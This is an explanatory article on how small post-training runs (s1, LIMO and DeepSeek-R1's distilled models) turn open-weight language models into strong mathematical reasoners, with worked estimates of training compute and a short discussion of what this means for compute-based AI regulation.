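# Capability gains from very small post-training budgets in reasoning models

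## What is post-training, and how is its size measured?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are adjusted during training. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The first prominent ones, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, came from companies with a great deal of hardware. In 2025 several much smaller teams got strong results in mathematics from about a thousand worked examples, a few hours on a few chips, or a few dollars of reinforcement learning. They could do this because they started from models that others had already trained at great expense. They then added post-training, which is any further training that changes a model's weights after the first big stage.

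### From pretraining to use

That first stage is pretraining. The model receives trillions of tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each token the training software adjusts the weights to make the true next token a little more probable. The resulting model can serve as a base model, the starting point for later training runs. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard pipeline in which post-training typically consists of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. People then send the finished model questions, and its weights normally stay fixed.

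Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same next-token training to a small, chosen set of examples. Each example pairs a question with a good answer. For a reasoning model, the answer includes the whole reasoning trace, so the model learns to reproduce the working as well as the result.

A stronger model often writes those traces. Training a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher is called distillation. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a variant in which a model trains on its own solutions after a filter removes the incorrect ones.

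The simplest form of distillation needs only the teacher's text, which anyone with access to the teacher can collect by asking it questions. Training the student requires access to its weights, the parameters that training adjusts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these online, so anyone with suitable chips can download them and continue training. Outsiders can send questions to a closed model and read its answers, but they can change its weights only if the company sells that as a service.

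Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without giving it example answers to copy. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of generating, evaluating and updating. The current model makes several attempts at each problem in a batch. An automatic checker scores them, for instance by comparing the final number with the known answer. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely, and the updated model attempts the next batch.

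One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same problem several times. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the computation used on those attempts. A model with random weights would almost never get an attempt right, which is why, as Shen and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning for language models always starts from a pretrained one.

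### Why longer working helps

A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it produces, so if it has to answer at once, a hard problem gets no more computation than an easy one. Writing a trace first lets the model use more. Ten thousand tokens of working take about a thousand times the computation of a ten-token answer. Each line of the working also becomes input for the next, so the model can build on an intermediate result, or catch a mistake and try another approach. Computation used while the model is producing its response is usually called test-time compute.

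OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1 improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), citing earlier work, reports that ten times as much test-time compute often helps roughly as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. The benefit is largest where a solution can be checked objectively, as in mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time.

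A long trace is not necessarily sound. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that long traces can copy a teacher's style or rationalise an answer that the model reached in some other way.

### Two ways to size a run

The size of a training run is a count of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission, set out the two usual estimates. One starts from the model and its data:

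training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The forward pass, which runs the token through the model, takes about two, and the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about four. If the training data repeats, each repetition counts again. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any given token, only the active ones count.

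The formula ignores some of the work that grows with the length of the text, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, against 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. Sequences longer than about 100,000 tokens need a more detailed formula, as does training that leaves most weights fixed, such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains only a small added set. Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for each fixed parameter, so LoRA saves only about a third of the arithmetic.

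The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak achieved

Peak speed comes from the chip's data sheet. For Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, it is about 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Real runs fall well short of peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60% of peak as typical for language models. *Estimation*, the methods page for the research group Epoch AI's database of models, gives 30 to 50% for large runs.

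The hardware view uses two units. A GPU-hour is one AI chip of any type running for one hour. An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one H100, which makes mixed hardware comparable. Epoch AI uses the example of ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that took about 2,500 days of chip time on the older V100. A V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second, about an eighth of an H100's, so the same job would take about 320 H100-days if both chips ran at the same fraction of their peak speed.

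In a hypothetical example, a team fine-tunes all 8 billion parameters of an open-weight model on 1,000 worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each, going through the set four times. The model trains on 20 million tokens in total, counting repeats.

- From the model and data: 6 × 8 billion × 20 million = 9.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.
- From the hardware: the log shows eight H100s busy for six minutes, or 0.8 GPU-hours. At an assumed 40% of peak, 8 × 360 × 990 trillion × 0.4 = 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

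The estimates differ by about a fifth because the 40% was a guess, and the chips actually achieved about 34%. Disagreement on this scale is normal. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two. They recommend the hardware method to regulators because it does not require a company to reveal its architecture or the size of its dataset. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the share of peak is often a guess.

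If the base model was pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, pretraining took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 500,000 times as much compute as the fine-tuning.

### Why the rule of thumb fails for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, unlike in pretraining and SFT, the model generates most of its training tokens during the run, and the factor of 6 leaves out the computation this takes. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) makes the usual correction by adding 2 × parameters × tokens sampled to 6 × parameters × tokens used in updates. Some methods also run every sampled token through a frozen reference model to keep the trained model from drifting too far. This adds another 2 operations per parameter per token, for a total of about 10 in *sGPO* (2026).

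If the same 8-billion-parameter model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, at 5,000 tokens per attempt, one pass through the problems produces 80 million tokens. At 10 operations per parameter per token, that takes 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The factor of 6 would count only 60% of this. Counting only the tokens in the dataset would be a much larger error. A thousand problem statements of 100 tokens each contain 100,000 tokens, which with the factor of 6 gives an estimate more than a thousand times too low. A thousand examples therefore require very different amounts of computation in the two kinds of training.

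The gap widens when many of the tokens the model processes are never used in an update. For a run on an 8-billion-parameter agent (a model that acts over many steps), *Divergent Paths* (2026) attributes 89% of the FLOP to generation and 11% to training. By the two-term formula, the model processed about 24 tokens in generation for each token it was trained on.

Sampling also takes a large share of training time. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step, and found 49% and 58% in their own tests, which used shorter answers. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84 to 91% when answers could run to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% when they could run to 32,000 or longer. Generation is limited more by memory speed than by arithmetic speed, and chips that finish early sit idle until the longest answer in the batch is done. The hardware formula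 includes sampling because it counts all the time the chips run, but an analyst who uses pretraining's figure of 40% of peak will probably overstate the number of operations performed.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project that trained Cantonese reasoning models, reports 1,697 GPU-hours for its RLVR stage and 327 for all its other training combined. Including failed attempts, the RLVR total is 2,472 GPU-hours.

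Erben and colleagues would include the sampling done in reinforcement learning in an official count of training computation, because it depends on the state of the model being trained. They would exclude failed experiments and reusable text that another model wrote beforehand. Under this approach, the count for a student distilled from a teacher's written answers includes none of the teacher's computation.

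### The three tests that recur

The small-budget projects mostly report their gains on the same three tests, all of which a program can mark.

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a qualifying round for the USA Math Olympiad. It has 30 problems a year across two exams, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing rarely works. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences between models are hard to interpret. Researchers report the exam year because a model's pretraining data may include older problems.

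MATH500 is a set of 500 problems from a larger collection of school competition mathematics. It is broader than AIME and generally easier.

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Specialists wrote them to be hard even for educated outsiders with a search engine. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. If a model's post-training was all mathematics, its GPQA Diamond score gives some indication of whether the improvement carries over to science.

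### Why the size of a run matters to enforcers

Limits on AI development usually count training computation, as with the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act. Erben and colleagues note that computation tracks capability reasonably well, that developers can estimate it before training starts, that outsiders can check it, and that it tracks cost and so directs regulators to the best-funded companies. These advantages are greatest when large gains require large runs. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that governance built around the model weakens as more progress comes from outside base-model training, and they list fine-tuning for a narrow use as one cheap source of such progress. Forethought raises the possibility that a model trained below a threshold could perform like one trained above it if given enough test-time compute. If a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP can turn an ordinary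 model into a strong reasoner, whoever enforces the limit has to decide whether to look for runs that small and whether finding them is feasible.

Gray-zone development is work that improves a model's abilities without the large training run that most limits were designed to cover. The minimum detectable footprint is the smallest project, in chips, computation, power and outside contacts, that a given monitoring system would probably notice. It depends on the monitor, because an inspector who reads electricity meters will miss different things from one who reads cloud-computing invoices. The hypothetical fine-tuning run above used eight chips for six minutes and, by Epoch AI's conversion factors, would draw about 11 kilowatts. Its outside contacts might be one download of a base model and, if a teacher model wrote the solutions, about a thousand requests to it.

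## How did about a thousand worked solutions produce a reasoning model?

In January 2025, a group drawn mainly from Stanford and the University of Washington reported a real run much like that hypothetical one. They wanted the simplest way to reproduce the abilities of o1, whose method OpenAI had not published. DeepSeek had already done so with several stages of training, using reinforcement learning on millions of samples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 worked solutions.

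They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters that Alibaba had already post-trained to follow instructions. It was a competent chat model that could do a fair amount of mathematics, but it did not write long reasoning traces.

### From 59,029 questions to 1,000

Most of the work went into choosing the examples. The team collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Just over half (30,660) came from NuminaMATH, a public collection of mathematics problems from websites. Others came from past AIME papers (1983 to 2021), science olympiads, and standardised tests such as the SAT and LSAT. The team also assembled two small sets of its own, one of 182 questions from the probability section of Stanford's PhD qualifying exams in statistics and one of 23 brain-teasers like those trading firms use in job interviews.

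The s1 team sent every question to Gemini Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model, and saved its reasoning traces and answers, which makes s1 a case of distillation. The team also checked its questions for overlap with the three tests it planned to use by searching for shared eight-grams (runs of eight consecutive words or tokens).

The team then filtered the questions for quality. It dropped those for which the request to Google had failed, leaving 54,116, and those with formatting faults such as references to missing images, leaving 51,581. It put 384 of these straight into the final set because they came from collections it trusted without further filtering.

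The team filtered for difficulty by testing each question on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and on the 32-billion-parameter model it was about to train. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their attempts with reference solutions. If either model got a question right, the team discarded it as too easy. This removed more than half of the questions, leaving 24,496.

To make the dataset, s1K, diverse, the team had Claude sort the questions into fields using the American Mathematical Society's subject classification, which also covers some science. The team then repeatedly picked a field at random and drew one question from it, favoring questions with long traces, until the set held 1,000 questions from 50 fields. It favored long traces on the assumption that harder problems take more tokens to solve.

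Many of the solutions in s1K are wrong; the automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of them. This is probably because the filters removed nearly every problem that a 32-billion-parameter model could solve and then favoured the longest traces, so Gemini was likely to fail on many of the problems that remained. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the errors on purpose because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning and did not need every answer to be right.

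Yang, s1's second author, later concluded that this kind of fine-tuning teaches patterns of reasoning rather than correct answers (*Continually Self-Improving AI*, Stanford dissertation, 2026). The training method makes this plausible, because the model learns to reproduce the whole trace, which may run to thousands of tokens, and the final answer is only a handful of them. A trace that ends on the wrong number can still demonstrate how to set up a problem sensibly, try a case, notice a mistake and go back.

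The fact that 53.6% of the traces in s1K were correct doesn't show whether correctness matters. A proper test would compare sets of traces that differ only in whether they are correct. In the follow-up dataset, s1K-1.1, 63.0% of the traces were correct and the resulting model, s1.1, was better, but the traces came from DeepSeek's R1, so the teacher changed along with the accuracy.

### The scores, and the 27%

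Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The resulting model, s1-32B, did much better than the model it started from in mathematics and somewhat better in science. Budget forcing, in the third row, controls the length of the trace while the model answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before fine-tuning | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1-32B | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
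| s1-32B with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |

In whole problems, AIME went from 8 right out of 30 to 15, and then to 17.

Muennighoff and colleagues report that s1-32B exceeds o1-preview, OpenAI's first released version of o1, "by up to 27%" on competition mathematics. That figure is a relative difference between AIME scores of 56.7% for s1-32B and 44.6% for o1-preview. The lead is 12.1 percentage points, or between three and four problems. s1-32B also led by 7.5 points on MATH500, but it trailed o1-preview by 13.7 points on GPQA Diamond. The full o1 scored higher than s1-32B on all three tests.

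The comparison with the teacher is perhaps more telling. Gemini scored 60.0 on the same AIME, so with budget forcing the student came within one problem of the model whose traces it had copied. (Google's interface for programs kept returning errors on test questions, so the team entered all 30 AIME problems into the web version by hand.)

Two other teams had recently trained 32-billion-parameter models on about 17,000 distilled examples each. Sky-T1, trained on traces from Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ, scored 43.3 on AIME 2024. Bespoke-32B, trained on traces from R1, scored 63.3. s1-32B scored between them with about a seventeenth of the data. The 20-point gap between Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B suggests that the choice of teacher matters a good deal, although the two projects may have differed in other ways.

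### Budget forcing

A reasoning model writes its trace, then a marker that ends the thinking and begins the answer. Budget forcing controls that marker while the model is running, without changing any weights. To cut a trace short, the software inserts the marker itself, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model gives its best answer so far. To lengthen a trace, the software blocks the marker and adds "Wait". The model then has to continue from an answer followed by "Wait", and a natural continuation is to check the working.

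In the team's example, the question is how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". The model goes through the letters, counts two and is about to stop. After the forced "Wait", it rereads the question, goes through the letters again and counts three.

Blocking the marker twice raised the AIME score from 50.0 to 53.3, or one more problem solved. Further repeats brought it to 56.7, at roughly 7,300 tokens of thinking. The score had levelled off by six repeats, and forcing the model on too often can send it into repetitive loops. The context window, the longest text the model can handle at once, also limits how long it can think.

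Choosing "Wait" over another word made little difference. With "Hmm" added twice instead, the model scored the same on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond and solved one fewer AIME problem. Blocking the end-of-thinking marker without adding any word left AIME at 50.0 and lowered MATH500 from 93.0 to 90.2. Capping the trace at about 30,000 tokens also helped slightly, raising GPQA Diamond from 56.6 to 57.6, because a model stuck in a loop then had to guess.

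Budget forcing extends a single line of working. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that if the model misunderstands the problem early on, it has to repair the mistake within the same trace, because there is no other attempt to switch to.

In another s1 experiment, the team set a maximum length and sampled traces until one came in under it. Accuracy fell as the limit rose. With a limit of 3,500 tokens, it took an average of 655 tries to get a short enough trace. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that a short trace is usually one in which the model took the right approach from the start, while a long one contains mistakes and backtracking. Extending a given attempt can still help, even though the longer of many attempts at the same problem tend to be less accurate.

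The original Qwen model apparently could not have reached these scores through the most obvious use of extra test-time compute, which is to sample many answers and take the most common one. The team tried this with up to 64 answers per question, and the model still scored below s1-32B. Of the nine additional AIME problems solved, seven came from fine-tuning and two from budget forcing.

### How much did the selection matter?

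To test their filters, Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same model on four other sets of examples. They scored the resulting models, and the one trained on s1K, with the 30,000-token cap.

The model scored 50.0 on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on s1K, and 36.7 after fine-tuning on a thousand randomly chosen examples. With a thousand examples chosen only for diversity, it scored 26.7, the same as before fine-tuning. The 95% confidence interval for that set's difference from s1K runs from 40 to 10 points worse, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Fine-tuning on the thousand longest traces also led to a lower AIME score than s1K, but that interval runs from 36.7 points worse to no difference.

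The selection made much less difference on the other two tests. The three cruder sets scored between 90.4 and 91.2 on MATH500, compared with 93.0 for s1K and 84.0 before fine-tuning. A random thousand examples produced 6.6 of the 9 points gained with s1K. On GPQA Diamond, the set of longest traces scored 59.6, two points above s1K, although the confidence interval for that difference includes zero. The careful filtering seems to have helped mainly on the hardest mathematics, while almost any thousand long traces from Gemini would have produced most of the improvement on easier problems.

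The fourth set was the whole pool of 59,000 examples. It scored 53.3 on AIME, 92.8 on MATH500 and 58.1 on GPQA Diamond, and training on it took 394 GPU-hours, compared with 7 for s1K. The team concludes that the extra data offers no substantial gain. That is a fair reading of the scores, but the interval for the AIME difference runs from 13.3 points worse to 20 points better for the larger set, so a test of 30 problems cannot rule out a sizeable advantage from the extra data.

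Training on the full pool took 394 GPU-hours, which would take about a day on the same 16 chips. Filtering reduced the GPU-hours for s1 by a factor of 56, but the unfiltered run was also small.

### The size of the run

Sixteen chips for 26 minutes comes to 6.9 GPU-hours, which Muennighoff and colleagues round to 7. At the H100's peak speed, the most that the run can have used is

7 × 3,600 seconds × 990 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

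If the chips achieved 40% of peak, it was about 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The formula based on the model and its data provides a rough check. At 6 × 32 billion operations per token, 10¹⁹ FLOP corresponds to about 52 million tokens, or 52,000 per example counting repeats, which would be, for example, ten passes through traces of 5,200 tokens. If the traces were shorter or the passes fewer, the chips were running below 40% of peak and the run used less than 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 20% of peak, it would have used 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

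For a model of this size, each trillion tokens of pretraining takes about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about 19,000 times as much as the fine-tuning. Muennighoff and colleagues note that pretraining spans trillions of tokens.

The 7 GPU-hours also cover only the last step. They exclude the 59,000 requests to Google, the attempts by two Qwen models at more than 50,000 questions, and the grading by Claude.

### LIMO

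A second team published a very similar result a few days later, in February 2025. In *LIMO* (short for "less is more"), Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 817 mathematics problems. They reported 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH500.

Their difficulty filter was much stricter than s1's. They started with tens of millions of problems from NuminaMath, past AIME exams, the MATH collection and elsewhere. First they removed whatever Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model specialised in mathematics, could solve in a few attempts. Then they had much stronger reasoning models, including R1, try the remaining problems several times, and kept only those that even these models rarely solved. Finally they sampled across areas of mathematics and levels of difficulty, and avoided choosing several problems that relied on the same idea.

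The set of solutions started with official ones where these existed, and others were added. The selection criteria were a clear structure, smaller steps where the argument was harder, and checks along the way.

LIMO has two versions with different numbers, and people quote both. The team's code repository, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), dates the second to 30 July 2025. The second version has a new dataset of 800 examples and a new model, which scores 63.3% on AIME 2024 and 95.6% on MATH500. Both versions start from the same model.

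The revised version also uses a more mechanical method to choose solutions, scoring each one with rules. A summary on the website AI Paper Delta, *LIMO*, lists four qualities of a good solution: detailed steps, self-checking (words such as "check" and "verify"), exploration ("perhaps", "might") and logical connectives ("therefore", "since"). These are largely features of style, so a solution can have many of them and still be poor mathematics. Li, Zhao and colleagues give a similar warning about long traces in general.

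| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| After fine-tuning on NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5 | 59.2 |
| LIMO, first version | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 |
| LIMO, revised, best 400 | 400 | 57.5 | 94.8 |
| LIMO, revised | 800 | 63.3 | 95.6 |
| LIMO, revised, best 2,000 | 2,000 | 69.6 | 95.8 |

### Where the 6.5% comes from

Ye and colleagues open by reporting that LIMO, trained on 817 examples, improves AIME performance "from 6.5% to 57.1%". The 6.5% is the score of a different fine-tuned model, which the team made by training the same Qwen model on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath. The two figures therefore don't show how much the 817 examples improved the original Qwen model.

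The model scored 16.5% on AIME before fine-tuning. Training on NuminaMath lowered that to 6.5% and cut its MATH500 score by 20 points. LIMO's first version therefore gained 40.6 points on AIME over the original model, rather than the 50.6 points it gained over the NuminaMath-trained one. This is still a very large gain. The page for the model's weights, *LIMO*, lists the 6.5% as "Previous SOTA" (state of the art), which cannot be right because the original model scored higher.

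The claimed 40.5-point average improvement over ten tests has the same problem, since it compares LIMO with models trained on a hundred times as much data. In the revised version, LIMO averages 78.1% over its full set of tests, compared with 32.3% for the NuminaMath model and 49.9% for the starting model. LIMO's gain over the starting model is therefore 28.2 points.

The NuminaMath result shows that fine-tuning on a large set of solutions can damage a good model. Ye and colleagues attribute the damage to uncurated reasoning chains. Fine-tuning on another large dataset, OpenThoughts-114k, did help, with an average of 58.3%, but LIMO's 800 examples did far better.

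The two projects also report different AIME 2024 scores for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 26.7% in s1 and 16.5% in LIMO, on the same 30 problems. The s1 team scored the model's most probable output once for each problem. LIMO's 16.5% does not correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 30, so it must be an average over several attempts. The measuring procedure alone made a difference of about three problems, which is a reason not to compare LIMO's 57.1% with s1's 56.7% too closely.

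Part of the gain carried over to other material. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, the revised model scored 67.6%, compared with 45.3% for the starting model. On GPQA Diamond it scored 70.7%, close to o1-preview's 73.3%, after training only on mathematics. The first version did worse on a newer exam. GAIR-NLP reports that it scored 44.6% on AIME 2025, which had just taken place, compared with 57.1% on the 2024 paper.

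### What the examples contributed, and what the base model did

The revised LIMO includes experiments that vary one factor at a time, starting with the number of examples. Ye and colleagues ranked a pool of 2,125 questions by the quality of their best solution and trained on the top 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000. Training on the top 400 produced most of the gain, raising the AIME score from 16.5% to 57.5%. This matches the first version's result with half as many examples, so the new selection was probably better.

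Ye and colleagues describe an early plateau after 800 examples, but their results fit this only loosely. On AIME, going from 800 to 1,200 examples added 0.9 points, but the model trained on 2,000 reached 69.6%, 6.3 points above the one trained on 800. That gain was slightly larger than the gain from 400 to 800. MATH500 scores did level off, but at around 95% they had little room to improve.

To test how the quality of solutions affects training, the team took 500 questions for which it had correct solutions from several models, sorted the solutions into five levels using its scoring rules, and trained a model on each level. Scores on both AIME 2024 and MATH500 were lower at each lower level. All of the solutions were correct, so the way a solution is written matters apart from its answer. This fits s1's success with a dataset in which nearly half the answers were wrong. However, the rules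 reward detail, so the better solutions were probably also longer, and length may account for some of the effect.

The difficulty of the questions mattered too. Ye and colleagues had R1 write solutions to three sets of 500 problems: easy ones from MATH, harder ones from MATH, and AIME problems. The model trained on AIME problems did best on AIME 2024, with 51.5%, an improvement they put at 16%. That result may reflect practice on the same kind of exam rather than the difficulty of the problems. The same model's 91.2% on MATH500 is better evidence, because it had not trained on any MATH problems.

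The starting model has a larger effect than any of these. Ye and colleagues ran the same LIMO fine-tuning on Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older Alibaba model with the same architecture and number of parameters. It scored 9.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 63.3% for the Qwen2.5 model, and was 30.4 points behind on MATH500. Alibaba had improved its pretraining data between the two generations, particularly in mathematics and code, and Ye and colleagues take the gap as support for their hypothesis that a few examples suffice once pretraining has supplied the knowledge. But pretraining may not account for the whole gap, because both models had already been through Alibaba's own post-training, which may also have changed between generations.

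Model size had a similar effect within one generation. With the same 800 examples and training recipe, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 68.3% on AIME 2024, while the 3-billion-parameter version scored 2.5%, or less than one problem out of 30.

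## What did DeepSeek-R1's distilled models add?

The s1 and LIMO teams relied on traces from reasoning models that others had built. DeepSeek had its own teacher model, R1, and could generate as many traces as it wanted. Alongside R1, in January 2025, it released six smaller models fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples, some 800 times as many as s1 used. Fine-tuning still took little computation compared with pretraining, so these models are good evidence of what a small amount of computation can do, though they don't show that a few thousand examples are enough.

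### How DeepSeek built the teacher

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes two reasoning models built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula.

The earlier model, R1-Zero, learned by RLVR alone, with no worked examples. At each step it made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and the GRPO method described above adjusted the weights. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the response followed the required format. Over 10,400 steps its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages:

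1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable traces. Most of the raw material was correct solutions by R1-Zero, which human annotators and another DeepSeek model rewrote in a more natural style.
2. It ran RLVR on the result, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It used the model from stage 2 to produce a large new training set, then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned that on the new set.
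4. It ran a second, shorter round of reinforcement learning that also covered general requests, with separately trained models judging how helpful and harmless the answers were.

The AIME scores after the four stages were 59.0%, 74.0%, 78.1% and 79.8%. R1-Zero had already reached 77.9% after the first long run, so in mathematics the four stages mostly reproduced its performance with more readable output.

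DeepSeek reports using 147,000 GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 of these hours, training R1 took 41,000, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost is $294,000. These figures exclude the pretraining of V3-Base and preparatory experiments with a smaller model on older chips.

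### The 800,000 samples

The training set from stage 3 is also the one DeepSeek used for the six small models.

| Type of sample | Number | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science and technology | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| All | 804,745 | 5,355 |

About 627,000 of the samples are reasoning problems. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each problem and kept only the correct ones. When a rule could not check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference answer. DeepSeek also discarded traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.

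The general samples cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar requests. Many came from the data DeepSeek had already used to post-train V3. General samples make up 22% of all samples but only about 6% of the tokens, because they are short.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of which model wrote the traces. Its appendix on distillation names R1, while its section on data names the model from stage 2. The stage 2 model must have written at least the reasoning samples, because R1 itself was trained on them. The distilled models therefore learned directly from a model that scored 74.0% on AIME.

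### Six students, one dataset

DeepSeek trained each student with ordinary SFT for two to three passes over the full set. It did not use reinforcement learning on the students, although it expected that doing so would improve them substantially. The mathematics problems came only from competitions held before 2023, which should have kept AIME 2024 problems out of the training data.

| Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
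|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| *For comparison, not distilled:* | | | |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 |

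*DeepSeek-R1* reports the six models' scores only after distillation, so the gains have to be estimated from other sources. For the 32-billion-parameter distilled model, the closest comparison is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's own post-trained version of the same base model. The s1 and LIMO teams measured it at 26.7% and 16.5% on AIME 2024, which suggests that distillation added roughly 46 to 56 points over ordinary post-training.

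In stage 3, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the same samples for the same number of passes, making it in effect a seventh student. It reached 78.1% on AIME 2024, so scores from this one dataset ranged from 28.9% to 78.1%, depending on the model trained. V3-Base also outscored the model that wrote the traces, which reached 74.0%. This may be because DeepSeek discarded the wrong answers, so V3-Base learned only from the teacher's correct ones.

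DeepSeek calls it remarkable that a model with 1.5 billion parameters outperforms "the best closed-source models". The claim holds on the two mathematics tests against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were not reasoning models. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, scored higher on the same AIME, at 79.2%. On the science test, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only nine points above guessing, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, it scored 16.9% against GPT-4o's 32.9%.

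### How large were the student runs?

DeepSeek gives the average length of its samples, so there is no need to guess it. One pass through the data is 804,745 × 5,355 ≈ 4.3 billion tokens. Assuming that every sample was used in full:

- The 1.5-billion-parameter student needed 6 × 1.5 billion × 4.3 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per pass, or about 0.8 to 1.2 × 10²⁰ for two to three passes.
- The 32-billion-parameter student needed about 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per pass, or 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ in total.

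The s1 run used about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training the smallest R1 student took roughly ten times as much, even though s1's model was more than twenty times larger. Training the 32-billion-parameter student, which is the same size as s1's model, took 170 to 250 times as much as the s1 run.

If H100s run at 40% of peak throughput, training takes about 50 to 80 H100-hours for the small student and 1,200 to 1,700 for the large one. Eight H100s could train the small student overnight and the large one in six to nine days. The larger run uses about 1% of the computation needed to pretrain a model of that size on one trillion tokens.

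Training all six student models took about 5,000 to 7,000 H100-hours in total, estimated by the same method. That is roughly as much compute as DeepSeek used to generate the data, and less than 5% of what it used for R1 and R1-Zero.

The extra data and computation improved scores less than one might expect. On AIME 2024, s1-32B scored 56.7% with budget forcing, 16 points below the R1 student of the same size. The gap was only 1.3 points on MATH500 and 2.5 on GPQA Diamond. LIMO's revised model, trained on 800 examples, beat the R1 student on both of those tests and trailed it by nine points on AIME. These comparisons are inexact because s1 and LIMO started from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B, the teachers differed, and each team ran its own tests.

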